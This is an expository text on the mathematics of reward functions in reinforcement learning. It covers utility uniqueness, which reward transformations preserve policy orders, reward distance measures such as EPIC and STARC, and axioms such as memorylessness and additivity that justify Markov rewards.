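The reason is the linearity of expected return in the occupancy measure. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the possible occupancy measures of a finite discounted MDP as a convex polytope, a flat-sided region that contains the straight line between any two of its points. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies the geometry of the corresponding set for tasks that end. Convexity means that mixing two policies with an initial coin toss is equivalent to following some single policy. To find this policy, one averages the two occupancy measures and, in each state, chooses each action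 in proportion to its averaged occupancy:

π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σ d(s, a′)

where the sum runs over the actions a′ in s. In a state that the mixture never visits, any choice will do.

With mixtures available, the uniqueness proof for utilities works for policies as well. Suppose that J and J′ rank all policies identically, and that some policies are better than others. Let B be a best policy and W a worst one. For any policy π, there is a probability p such that

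J(π) = p·J(B) + (1 − p)·J(W)

The right side is the expected return of following B with probability p and W otherwise. Some single policy has the same occupancy measure as this mixture, so it ties with π under J. Since J′ gives the same ranking, the two must also tie under J′, and because J′ is linear in the occupancy measure too,

J′(π) = p·J′(B) + (1 − p)·J′(W)

The same p appears in both equations, so every policy lies at the same fraction of the distance from the worst policy to the best under J and J′. Therefore J′ = aJ + b for some positive a.

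A ranking without mixtures would be only ordinal, so it would not fix J up to scale and shift. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) shows that this limitation matters for language models, which are policies that assign each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Suppose that one model's response is better by 100 on a medical prompt, while another model's responses are better by 0.2 on each of two other prompts. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, but the first is better overall by 99.6. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only which response wins can always find the most preferred model. They propose asking people how much they would pay for each improvement, which measures differences in utility if a dollar is worth the same in every comparison.

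Skalse and colleagues had left the policy order for future work, and Skalse and Abate (2022) completed the analysis. They proved that two reward functions have the same policy order exactly when a combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- multiplying all rewards by the same positive number;
- potential shaping with any potential function;
- redistributing rewards among the possible next states without changing the average reward of any state-action pair.

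The second change is broader than before because the initial states may now have different potentials. Suppose that the agent starts in S half the time and otherwise in a new state T, where its only action leads to End with a reward of 2. Shaping with Φ(S) = 4 and all other potentials at zero lowers the return of every trajectory from S by 4 and leaves the one from T unchanged. Every policy loses 2 on average, so the policy order stays the same. But the short trajectory from S used to be better than the trajectory from T, at 5 against 2, and is now worse, at 1 against 2. Someone who compares lotteries over trajectories would notice the reversal. No policy can act on it, since the agent does not choose where it starts. In general,

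J′(π) = J(π) − Σ μ(s)Φ(s)

so only the average potential of the initial states matters.

The third change allowed the final rewards of 11 and 0 to be swapped. They can become any two numbers that average 5.5, since each ending has a probability of 1/2. Skalse and Abate assume that the agent can reach every state. If it can't, the rewards in unreachable states can also take any value.

Skalse and Abate count dimensions to prove that no other changes preserve J. A discounted MDP with 10 states and 4 actions, for example, has 40 state-action pairs, so 40 average rewards determine J. A policy has 3 free probabilities in each state, because the fourth follows from the others, so the occupancy measures fill a 30-dimensional region. This region does not pass through the origin, so fixing J for all policies imposes 31 independent conditions on the 40 average rewards and leaves a 9-dimensional family.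 Potential functions that average zero over the initial states also leave J unchanged. They consist of 10 potentials with one condition, so they form a 9-dimensional family too. This second family lies inside the first, so the two are identical.

These equivalences hold for a particular environment, and some of them fail when it changes. If the chance of the lucky ending falls from 1/2 to 0.3, going long is worth 3.3 under the original rewards and 7.7 under the swapped ones. The agent should then go short under the first reward function and long under the second, although both produced the same policy order at even odds. Skalse and colleagues prove that the discrepancy can be arbitrarily large. For example, final rewards of −230.75 for lucky and 241.75 for unlucky also average 5.5 at even odds, but they average 100 at the new odds. A program that learned its reward function only from the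 policy order in the first environment could therefore assign almost any value to going long in the second.

Potential shaping is more robust because its formula contains no transition probabilities. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* concludes that rewards related by shaping remain equivalent when the environment's dynamics change. But the formula does contain γ. With γ = 0.9, short is optimal in the original small MDP, at 5 against 4.95. If a designer shapes the rewards with Φ(M) = 3 as if γ were 1, the rewards become 3 for "long" and 8 or −3 at the end. With γ = 0.9, going long is then worth 3 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 5.25 and becomes optimal. The correct shaping reward for "long" is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which brings the expected return back to 4.95. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that shaping with the wrong discount factor can change the optimal policies in any environment where actions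 affect what happens next.

### Agreement on the optimal policy alone

Two reward functions can have the same optimal policy but differ in many of the other preferences they express. In the small MDP, raising the lucky ending's reward from 11 to 12 raises the expected return of going long from 5.5 to 6, so always going long remains optimal. But the break-even probability of lucky falls from 5/11 to 5/12. A gamble that gives lucky with 43 percent probability and unlucky otherwise was worth 4.73, less than short, and is now worth 5.16, more than short.

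This change doesn't affect the policy order in the small MDP, because its policies differ only in q, the probability of going long, and a higher q is better under both reward functions. The order does change if S has a third action, "stop", that leads straight to End with a reward of 0. A policy that goes long with probability x and stops otherwise has an expected return of 5.5x under the old reward function and 6x under the new one. Always going short returns 5 under both, so the two policies tie at x = 10/11 under the old function and x = 5/6 under the new one. At x = 0.87, the policy that mixes long and stop is worse than always going short under the old rewards, with an expected return of 4.785, but better under the new ones, with 5.22. The two reward functions therefore have the same optimal policy but different policy orders.

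Skalse and colleagues describe everything that the set of optimal policies leaves open. One can choose a new value Ψ(s) for each state freely, except that terminal states keep the value 0. The average reward for each action must then satisfy

R′(s, a) + γ·E[Ψ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that were optimal and strict inequality for all the others. E[Ψ(s′)] is the average value of the next state. Keeping the values at 5.5 for S and M, for example, fixes the average rewards along the long route but allows "short" and "stop" to have any rewards below 5.5. A reward of −100 for "short" and 5.4 for "stop" would make stopping far better than going short, the opposite of the original ranking, without affecting the optimal policy.

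This is consistent with the result of Ng and colleagues that potential shaping is necessary as well as sufficient for preserving the optimal policy. They wanted a bonus that works without further assumptions about the MDP, whereas raising 11 to 12 is safe only because going long was already optimal. If the lucky ending's reward had been 9.5, going long would have been worth 4.75, and the same increase of 1 would have raised that value to 5.25 and changed the optimal policy.

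*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that a bonus preserves the optimal policies for every reward function if and only if it preserves the whole policy order for every reward function. When all rewards are zero, every policy is optimal, so a bonus that preserves the optimal policies must give every policy the same expected return. Adding it to any other reward function then shifts all expected returns equally and leaves the policy order unchanged.

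Reward functions that share an optimal policy can still lead to different behaviour when an agent fails to find that policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that finding it is often impossible in complex environments such as robotics. Training usually ends with a suboptimal policy, so the reward function has to rank suboptimal policies correctly for a higher score to mean a better policy. In the example with "stop", an agent that failed to learn the long route would choose "short" under the original rewards, but would choose "stop" if "short" had a reward of −100 and "stop" had 5.4.

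The table lists how much freedom each kind of comparison leaves in the choice of reward function. For a ranking of trajectories without lotteries, Skalse and colleagues proved only a lower bound on this freedom, because the exact amount depends on the MDP.

| Comparison | Freedom left in the return | Freedom left in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lotteries over complete trajectories | G′ = aG + b, with a > 0 | Positive scaling; shaping with equal potentials at all initial states; any values on unreachable transitions |
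| Complete trajectories without lotteries | Any strictly increasing transformation of G that a Markov reward can produce | At least the same as for lotteries, and more in some MDPs |
| All policies | J′ = aJ + b, with a > 0; returns of individual trajectories can change their order | Positive scaling; shaping with any potentials; redistribution among next states; any values in unreachable states |
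| Optimal policies only | Any change to J that keeps the same policies at the top | Any reward function with the same set of optimal actions in every state |

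## What reward numbers, differences and ratios mean

Many reward functions represent the same preferences, so a statement can be true of one and false of another. We can therefore turn Abel and Ho's question about what a reward of 7 means into a test. A statement about rewards is meaningful only if it stays true or stays false under every transformation of the rewards that preserves the preferences.

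### Applying the test

Shaping the small MDP with Φ(S) = −2 and Φ(M) = 3 changes the rewards to 7 for "short", 5 for "long", and 8 or −3 at the end. The returns of the short, lucky and unlucky trajectories each rise by 2, from 5, 11 and 0 to 7, 13 and 2, so no preference between lotteries over complete trajectories changes.

| Statement | Original | Shaped copy | Meaningful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step "short" is worth 7 | False (5) | True (7) | No |
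| The final reward of the unlucky route is negative | False (0) | True (−3) | No |
| Lucky is more than twice as good as short | True (11/5 = 2.2) | False (13/7 ≈ 1.9) | No |
| The gap between lucky and short is 1.2 times the gap between short and unlucky | True (6/5) | True (6/5) | Yes |
| In S, going long is worth more than going short | True (5.5 against 5) | True (7.5 against 7) | Yes |

One counterexample is enough to reject the first three statements. The fourth is meaningful because scaling and shifting preserve ratios of utility differences. The fifth compares action values, which are the expected returns from taking an action and then following a given policy. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the difference between two actions stays the same. Scaling multiplies that difference by a positive number, which can change its size, 0.5,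 but not its sign, so only the sign is meaningful.

The size of a difference becomes meaningful when it is compared with another difference. If S also has the action "stop", with a reward of 0, "short" is better than "stop" by 5, which is ten times the amount by which "long" is better than "short". This ratio is the same in the shaped copy, where "stop" has a reward of 2. Comparing a step with stopping also lets a designer call the step good or bad without relying on the sign of its reward. In this sense "short" is good because it is better than "stop". Immediate rewards can't replace action values in these comparisons, because the rewards for "short" and "long" differ by 5 in the original and by only 2 in the copy.

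Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proves that subtraction is essentially the only way to measure how much value something adds. Let J be the utility of the whole and M the utility of what was already there. If the utility scale changes from u to au + b, a sensible measure f of the added value should change only by the factor a:

f(aJ + b, aM + b) = a·f(J, M)

Setting a = 1 and b = −M gives f(J, M) = f(J − M, 0), so only the difference matters. Setting b = 0 shows that doubling the difference doubles f. If f is also smooth at zero and increases with J, then f(J, M) = k(J − M) for some positive k. Vassend notes that the advantage of an action, its value minus the value of the state, is a special case of this formula.

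Whether these statements are meaningful depends on which preferences are held fixed. If only the policy order must be preserved, a designer may swap the final rewards of 11 and 0, so the fourth statement fails. The swap doesn't change the differences between action values, because they depend only on average rewards. If only the optimal policy must be preserved, the ratio of 10 also loses its meaning, because "short" and "stop" can then have any rewards below 5.5.

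Raw reward totals are also unreliable in practice for comparing agents trained under different reward functions. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) trained agents to defend a simulated computer network under five reward functions and scored them all on the same ground-truth measure. In one setting, agents trained on two of the functions both scored 0.9 on that measure, but their mean rewards per episode were 100 and 75.

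### Acceptable odds and felt intensity

A ratio of utility differences passes the test because it restates a break-even probability as odds. With a break-even probability of 5/11, the ratio is 6/5, which means that the person prefers the gamble as long as unlucky is less than 1.2 times as likely as lucky. The axioms do not justify also reading the ratio as a strength of feeling, with getting lucky instead of short pleasing the person 1.2 times as much as getting short instead of unlucky.

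Suppose that satisfaction could be measured directly. Ana's satisfaction with lucky, short and unlucky is 11, 5 and 0, but she dislikes risk and ranks lotteries by the average square root of her satisfaction. Ben's satisfaction is 3.32, 2.24 and 0, the square roots of Ana's numbers, and he ranks lotteries by his average satisfaction. Both are indifferent between short and a lottery that gives lucky with probability 0.67 and unlucky otherwise. They also agree about every other lottery, so they have the same von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. Yet going from short to lucky adds more satisfaction than going from unlucky to short for Ana (6 against 5), and less for Ben (1.08 against 2.24). We therefore cannot tell from someone's choices between lotteries whether they dislike risk or their satisfaction grows more slowly at the top.

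Nineteenth-century economists used "utility" to mean satisfaction, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory seemed to some readers to have made satisfaction measurable. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1954 that the old and new notions were different, since the new numbers served to predict choices between gambles. According to Quiggin's *Expected utility* (2002), von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the cardinal nature of their function had normative significance. Leonard Savage, who extended their theory to subjective probabilities, warned against confusing it with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations".

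Defenders of a richer reading can add an axiom, described in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015), that assumes people can compare the sizes of improvements between certain outcomes. It requires a half-half mixture of x and y to be at least as good as one of z and w exactly when the improvement from z to x is at least as large as the improvement from y to w. Ben satisfies this axiom and Ana does not. Fleurbaey and Mongin consider it question-begging as a defense, because it assumes the link between gambling and intensity that the critics doubt. Reinforcement learning doesn't need this link, because a designer who chooses final rewards of 11 and 0 decides which odds the agent should accept without making any claim about how strongly anyone feels.

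### Adding the utilities of different people

Even if utility did measure intensity, each person's scale would have its own unit. Cara and Dan are the two people from earlier who break even at 5/11 and 0.6, respectively. If both scales run from 0 to 11, short is worth 5 to Cara and 6.6 to Dan, and the long gamble is worth 5.5 to each. Their utilities add up to 11.6 for short and 11 for long, so short seems better for the pair.

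But 110, 50 and 0 represent Cara's preferences equally well. The totals are then 56.6 for short and 60.5 for long, so the ranking reverses, as it does whenever Cara's unit grows by a factor of more than 2.2. The shifts don't affect the ranking, because they add the same amount to both options, but the ratio of the units does. Neither person's preferences determine that ratio, so someone has to choose it. One choice is to give everyone a best outcome of 1 and a worst of 0, which counts a person with little at stake as much as a person whose life is at stake. The same problem arises with two artificial agents, because a reward of 10 for one equals a reward of 10 for the other only by convention.

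This gap matters in a long debate about utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, a ranking of what is better overall must follow a weighted sum of individual von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. He took this as a justification of utilitarianism. Amartya Sen objected that utilitarians add up well-being, and no one had shown that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure well-being. Sen wrote that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such – only linearity". John Weymark added that even the linearity depends on a convention. Any increasing transformation of a person's expected utility represents the same preferences, but after most such transformations the overall ranking no longer follows a weighted sum of the new utilities.

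Harsanyi replied that anyone who accepted the axioms would have to choose as a utilitarian does, and that refusing to call the utilities "welfare" only disguised this. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi on different grounds. A cubic package that is "twice as big" as another may have twice the side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Greaves tentatively concludes that "twice the gain in well-being" was similarly indeterminate before decision theory. If so, Harsanyi gave the phrase a precise meaning without contradicting an established one. Greaves still accepts the objection about units, so Harsanyi's argument supports at most a weighted sum.

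Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen without relying on the meaning of words. They start with a utilitarian who ranks certain outcomes by the sum of people's welfare, whatever welfare is, and assume that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. Harsanyi's theorem then says that a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities must give the same ranking. Each person's utility is an increasing function fᵢ of their welfare wᵢ, so for some increasing function f,

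f(w₁ + … + wₙ) = f₁(w₁) + … + fₙ(wₙ)

Moving a unit of welfare from one person to another leaves the left side unchanged, so the first person's utility must fall by exactly as much as the second person's rises, whatever their starting welfare levels. If the set of outcomes is rich enough, each person's utility must therefore be a straight-line function of their welfare, with the same slope for everyone. This means that each person's welfare and utility differ only by scale and shift.

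The argument depends on the extension to lotteries. In such a rich setting, a utilitarian who counts Ana's satisfaction as 11, 5 and 0 cannot both respect her preferences between gambles and rank social lotteries by expected utility. Someone who shares Sen's view can give up one of these conditions. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded that John Broome and Mathias Risse, in another defense, had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still rejected their defense on normative grounds.

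### Distances between reward functions

Researchers who train a program to learn a reward function want to know how close it came to the true one. The obvious measure, L2 distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences), can mislead because it compares the raw numbers rather than the preferences they express. The shaped copy at the start of this section is 6.9 away from the original, although every preference is the same. Lowering the lucky ending's reward from 11 to 9 moves the function only 2 away but makes "short" optimal. In an extreme case from *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), multiplying a reward function by a tiny positive number and by the negative of that number produces two functions that are almost identical in L2 distance but rank all policies in opposite orders.

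Another way to evaluate a learned reward is to train an agent on it and see how the agent behaves. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) objects that a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward. A good result can mislead too. If a user ranks A above B above C and the program learns A above C above B, the agent correctly goes to A while A is available, but then goes to C, the user's last choice, when it isn't.

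Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first converts each reward function into a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, Y) − R(s, A, Y) − γR(X, A, Y)]

Here A is a random action, and X and Y are independent random states from the same distribution. Let m be the average potential under that distribution. Shaping R with Φ changes the four terms by

- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),
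- γ²m − γΦ(s′),
- −γm + Φ(s), and
- −γ²m + γm,

which add up to zero, so all shaped versions have the same standard form. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions and converts it into the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation ignores scale and shift. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

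EPIC does not remove redistribution among the possible next states, which also preserves the policy order. STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, does. One version replaces each reward by

E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

where the average is over the next state and V is the value function of some fixed policy. It then divides the results by their overall size and measures the distance between them. In the small MDP, with V taken from a policy that chooses "long" half the time, the calculation gives:

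| Reward function | Raw distance from original | Standard form ("short", "long", action in M) | STARC distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | −0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0 |
| Shaped copy | 6.9 | −0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0 |
| Lucky reward lowered to 9 | 2 | 0.25, −0.25, 0 | 2 |

The distance of 2 is the largest possible because the last function reverses the whole policy order. The entries in the standard form are the actions' advantages under the fixed policy, which, as shown earlier, are meaningful up to scale.

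Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions have the same policy order. They also prove that the distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. This regret is the most expected return an agent can lose by following the wrong reward function, as a fraction of the range of expected returns. Any other distance that gives both bounds can differ from STARC only by bounded factors. EPIC also gives an upper bound, but that bound grows with the size of the rewards. It would be almost useless in the small MDP with Φ(M) = 1,000, where rewards would be about 1,000 while expected returns still ranged over only 0.5.

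Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated MDPs, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the STARC version that used the same L2 measurements. But EPIC has the advantage of not depending on the transition probabilities, so its upper bound on regret also covers environments in which no one has yet tested the agent. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give a lower bound across all environments, because in some of them actions have no effect and no policy has any regret.

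Both methods are hard to apply to large tasks. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike those in their training data, where the rewards may be inaccurate. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a 10-by-10 grid with at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, where an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. They propose a distance that tolerates missing transitions, and criticize STARC for needing value functions, which can take nearly as much computation as training a policy.

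EPIC is still in use. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) scores predicted rewards with a simplified version for rewards that depend only on the state reached. For such rewards, the correction terms add up to a constant, so the correlation of the raw rewards is enough. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC to show that fine-tuning a model that processes images and text brings its rewards closer to the true ones.

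*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) applies EPIC to reward functions that language models wrote and revised for simulated robots. On ten robot-arm tasks, these rewards were about 0.2 to 0.3 from the reference reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But closeness did not predict how well the trained robots scored, with rank correlations of −0.08 on these tasks and 0.08 on a second set. Gleave and colleagues had found that EPIC did predict training success. One possible reason is that the newer study measured distance on transitions from a competent policy, which may reveal little about the rewards a policy encounters early in training. A reference reward can also be a poor standard. On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, nine learned policies earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, but the two human raters judged all nine unnatural.

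### Reward as a training signal

Reward represents preferences, but a learning algorithm also uses it to update the policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a trade-off between these two roles. A reward given only for completing a task can match the designer's intent closely but be too rare to learn from. Adding other rewards can speed up learning, but it can also distort the goal.

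Two reward functions that represent the same preferences can also train an agent differently. Suppose the agent in the small MDP goes long with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and learns by adjusting θ. A basic policy-gradient method makes actions more likely in proportion to the return G that follows them. It adds αG(1 − q) to θ after the agent goes long and subtracts αGq after it goes short, where α is a small step size that the designer chooses.

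With α = 0.1 and q = 1/2, θ changes by +0.55 after a lucky episode, 0 after an unlucky one and −0.25 after a short one. The average change is +0.0125, which slightly favors the better action. Multiplying all rewards by 100 leaves the optimal policy the same but multiplies these changes by 100. A single short episode then lowers θ by 25, after which the agent goes long only about once in 70 billion episodes and has almost no chance to correct the error. Dividing α by 100 would restore the original changes exactly, so for this method the scale of the reward acts as part of the step size.

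Shaping with Φ(S) = −100 instead shifts every return up by 100, and the changes in θ become +5.55, +5 and −5.25. Their average is still +0.0125, but the noise is now hundreds of times larger than that average, and one short episode lowers q from 0.5 to about 0.005. Many algorithms avoid this by subtracting an estimate of the state's value from the return before each update. This cancels the shift and leaves, on average, the advantage of the chosen action.

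## From memoryless preferences to a sum of rewards

Preferences over lotteries of fragments that satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) axioms have a utility function u, and a designer can always convert u into a reward. The designer first uses the free shift to give the empty fragment a utility of 0. If h is the history so far and t is the next transition, the reward for t is then the utility that t adds:

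r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t means h followed by t. When these rewards are added along a fragment, the intermediate utilities cancel, so the sum is the utility of the whole fragment. An agent that maximizes the expected sum of rewards therefore maximizes expected utility.

Bowling and colleagues say that the reward hypothesis holds only trivially in this case, because the reward depends on the entire history. One example is the robot that should open a door only after knocking. If "knock, then open" has a utility of 1 and everything else has 0, the reward for opening is 1 after a knock and 0 otherwise. These rewards are correct, but the robot can't compute them from its latest transition alone. In general it would need a complete memory of the past, which a limited agent, or even an outside observer, may be unable to keep. If 10 transitions are possible at every step, there are 10²⁰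 histories of 20 steps, and each could have its own reward. A Markov reward needs only one number per transition, but it requires axioms that relate the utilities of different fragments.

### Koopmans's stationarity

The economist Tjalling Koopmans had studied a similar problem that did not involve chance. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), he considered preferences over infinite consumption programs and showed that a few simple postulates imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programs. According to the HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach inspired him to look for axioms under which a discounted sum represents preferences over programs.

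The best-known postulate is stationarity. Write αx for the program that starts with consumption α and continues with program x one period later. Stationarity requires that

αx ≿ αy exactly when x ≿ y

Someone who prefers one apple today to two apples tomorrow must then also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31 days. But many people would wait the extra day in the second case. Such violations have led economists to models of hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows.

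Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, combine stationarity with a condition on trade-offs: what happens from the third period on must not affect how a person trades the first period against the second. Together with some technical conditions, this gives the value of a program as

u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …

The discount factor ρ is unique and lies between 0 and 1, and u is unique up to scale and shift. Lotteries are unnecessary because trade-offs between periods fix the scale.

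Bleichrodt and his coauthors also corrected a flaw in Koopmans's original theorem. Koopmans assumed that people can rank every conceivable program, which forces u to be bounded. If ρ were 1/2 and u had no upper limit, some program would have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each period would contribute 2 to the sum, making it infinite. The corrected theorem covers only programs whose distant future has little effect on preferences.

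Koopmans's result does not carry over directly to an MDP. In a consumption program, any amount can follow any other, whereas the transition from M to End can follow "long" but not "short". The environment also involves chance, which most axiomatic justifications of discounting had left out.

### Memorylessness and the reward multiplier

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add one axiom to the four vNM axioms. Let τ be a fragment, and let L and M be lotteries over fragments that begin in the state where τ ends. Memorylessness requires that

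τ·L ≿ τ·M exactly when L ≿ M

A courier with an hour to deliver a parcel violates this axiom. From the depot, the last leg takes 25 minutes on a toll road or 35 minutes on a free road. If reaching the depot took 20 minutes, both roads are fast enough and the courier prefers the free one. If it took 30 minutes, only the toll road is fast enough, so the preference reverses although the courier is in the same place. Adding the elapsed time to the state removes the problem, because the two situations are then different states.

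Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that preferences satisfy the vNM axioms and memorylessness if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) for each transition such that u(empty) = 0 and

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ)

The proof applies the uniqueness theorem for utility. Let t be a transition that ends in state s′. For every lottery L over fragments from s′, let v(L) = u(t·L), the utility of L with t placed in front. Placing t in front of a lottery is the same as placing it in front of each fragment in the lottery, so v(L) is an expected value, just as u(L) is. By memorylessness, v(L) ≥ v(M) exactly when u(L) ≥ u(M). Therefore u and v are expected utility functions for the same preferences, and they can differ only by a positive scale m(t) and a shift r(t). If τ is empty, the equation becomes r(t) = u(t), so the reward for a transition is the utility of that transition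 on its own.

The converse is easier to prove, because putting any past in front of two lotteries multiplies their utilities by the same positive number and adds the same constant, which preserves their order.

The formula has the form of the Bellman equation, the basic recursion of reinforcement learning, in which the value of a course of action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Textbooks usually define the return as a discounted sum and derive the recursion from it. Here the recursion follows from the uniqueness theorem, with no assumption that utility is a sum.

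The shaped small MDP with Φ(M) = 3 is an example. "Long" has a reward of 3, and the final rewards are 8 and −3. The table gives the utilities of three continuations from M, both on their own and after "long". The last column gives the break-even probability for stopping at M.

| Preferences | Lucky ending | Stop at M | Unlucky ending | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting in M | 8 | 0 | −3 | 3/11 |
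| After "long", multiplier 1 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 3/11 |
| After "long", multiplier 1/2 | 7 | 3 | 1.5 | 3/11 |
| After "long", not memoryless | 11 | 6 | 0 | 6/11 |

Memorylessness keeps the break-even probability at 3/11. When starting in M, the person in the last row prefers an even gamble on the two endings to stopping (2.5 against 0), but after taking "long" they prefer stopping (6 against 5.5).

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call an MDP with such multipliers an affine-reward MDP. Exponential utility, a common model of risk aversion, is one instance. The reward is unique up to positive scaling. The multiplier for a transition is unique unless every continuation after that transition is exactly as good as stopping, in which case any positive multiplier works.

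Memoryless preferences also allow memoryless behavior. When a continuation τ′ follows a past τ, the total utility is u(τ) + m(τ)u(τ′), where m(τ) is the product of the multipliers so far. The agent can no longer change u(τ) or m(τ), so it only needs to maximize the expected value of u(τ′), which depends on the present state. For endless tasks, this argument also requires utilities to converge as fragments get longer.

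### Discount factors that vary

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already derived a similar recursion from preferences over "prospects", each consisting of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. Pitis avoided comparing trajectories alone because a trajectory records what happened but not what the agent risked. For example, if a robot drives along a cliff edge and does not fall, it is unclear whether someone judging the trajectory should count the danger.

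Pitis uses seven axioms. Four are the vNM axioms in a form suited to strict preference. The other three are:

- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: if two policies produce the same behavior from a state, they are equally good there.
- Dynamic consistency: the plan that a person prefers before taking an action is still the better plan after the action, while the next state is unknown.
- Horizon continuity: following a policy for n steps before switching to another approaches the utility of never switching as n grows.

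Pitis also assumes that preferences over prospects do not depend on time or earlier history, and shows that recording enough of the history in the state can always make this true.

Dynamic consistency does the same work as memorylessness. The utilities of plans before and after an action a represent the same preferences, so they differ only by scale and shift:

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a)·E[U(s′, Π)]

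where aΠ means taking a and then following policy Π. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, obtains this equation again with lotteries over deterministic plans only, and leaves the agent's own random choices to separate axioms.

The multiplier Γ can vary from one action to another, so the axioms do not justify the single discount factor of a standard MDP. In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down to a lower path but not climb back up. The utilities Pitis assigns to seven routes satisfy all the axioms, but no three-state MDP with a fixed γ fits them. At γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the optimal policy give two of the paths utilities of −30 and −20, which reverses their intended order.

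The multiplier Γ can even exceed 1. Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein had found similar recursions in economics, but with multipliers of at most 1, because they required bounded utility for every conceivable sequence. Suppose an action has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 2. Repeating it n times before a trajectory with a utility of 1 gives a utility of 2ⁿ, which grows without bound as n increases. Pitis objects that such a sequence may be impossible, like repeating the same opening pawn move in chess, and that a person need not have any preference about it. Multipliers above 1 are therefore acceptable as long as there is enough discounting in the long run, which horizon continuity ensures.

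An ordinary MDP can still reproduce the best policy. Let U* be the utility under optimal behavior. For any γ below 1, Pitis defines the reward

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)]

and proves that the optimal policy and its values then match the true ones. Worse policies may come out in the wrong order. Suppose that "long" has a reward of 3 and a multiplier of 1/2, that the agent in M can choose between endings worth 8 and −3, and that "short" is worth 1. Going long is worth 7 with the good ending and 1.5 with the bad one, so both are better than "short". With γ = 0.9, Pitis's formula gives "long" a reward of 7 − 0.9 × 8 = −0.2. The good ending still brings the total to 7, but the bad one brings it to −2.9, now worse than "short". An agent that often makes mistakes in M would be wrong to avoid "long" on the basis of these rewards.

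Variable multipliers are hard to specify by hand. Pitis notes that raising a discount factor from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant, endless reward by more than 10 percent. Preferences over prospects are also hard to observe, since an agent only chooses between prospects that start in its current state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider their own approach simpler because it adds only one axiom and compares finite fragments, which one can at least list.

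### Additivity

The undiscounted sum of rewards requires a multiplier of 1 for every transition. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh obtain it by replacing memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be two pasts that end in the same state, let L and M be lotteries that start there, and let N and K be any other lotteries. Additivity requires that

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

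exactly when the same holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁. Changing the past on both sides must not change the preference, even when the two sides also differ in what happens with probability 1 − p. If N and K are the same, Independence removes them, and with an empty τ₂ what remains is memorylessness.

To see why this makes the multiplier 1, start with a lottery that gives a fragment τ or the empty fragment ε with equal probability. The order of the two halves makes no difference:

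½τ + ½ε ∼ ½ε + ½τ

Additivity allows us to put a transition t in front of the first half on each side:

½(t·τ) + ½ε ∼ ½t + ½τ

In terms of utilities, r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ), so m(t) = 1 whenever u(τ) is not zero. If every continuation has zero utility, the multiplier has no effect and can be set to 1. The preferences therefore have a reward function whose sum along any fragment is that fragment's utility. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also prove the converse.

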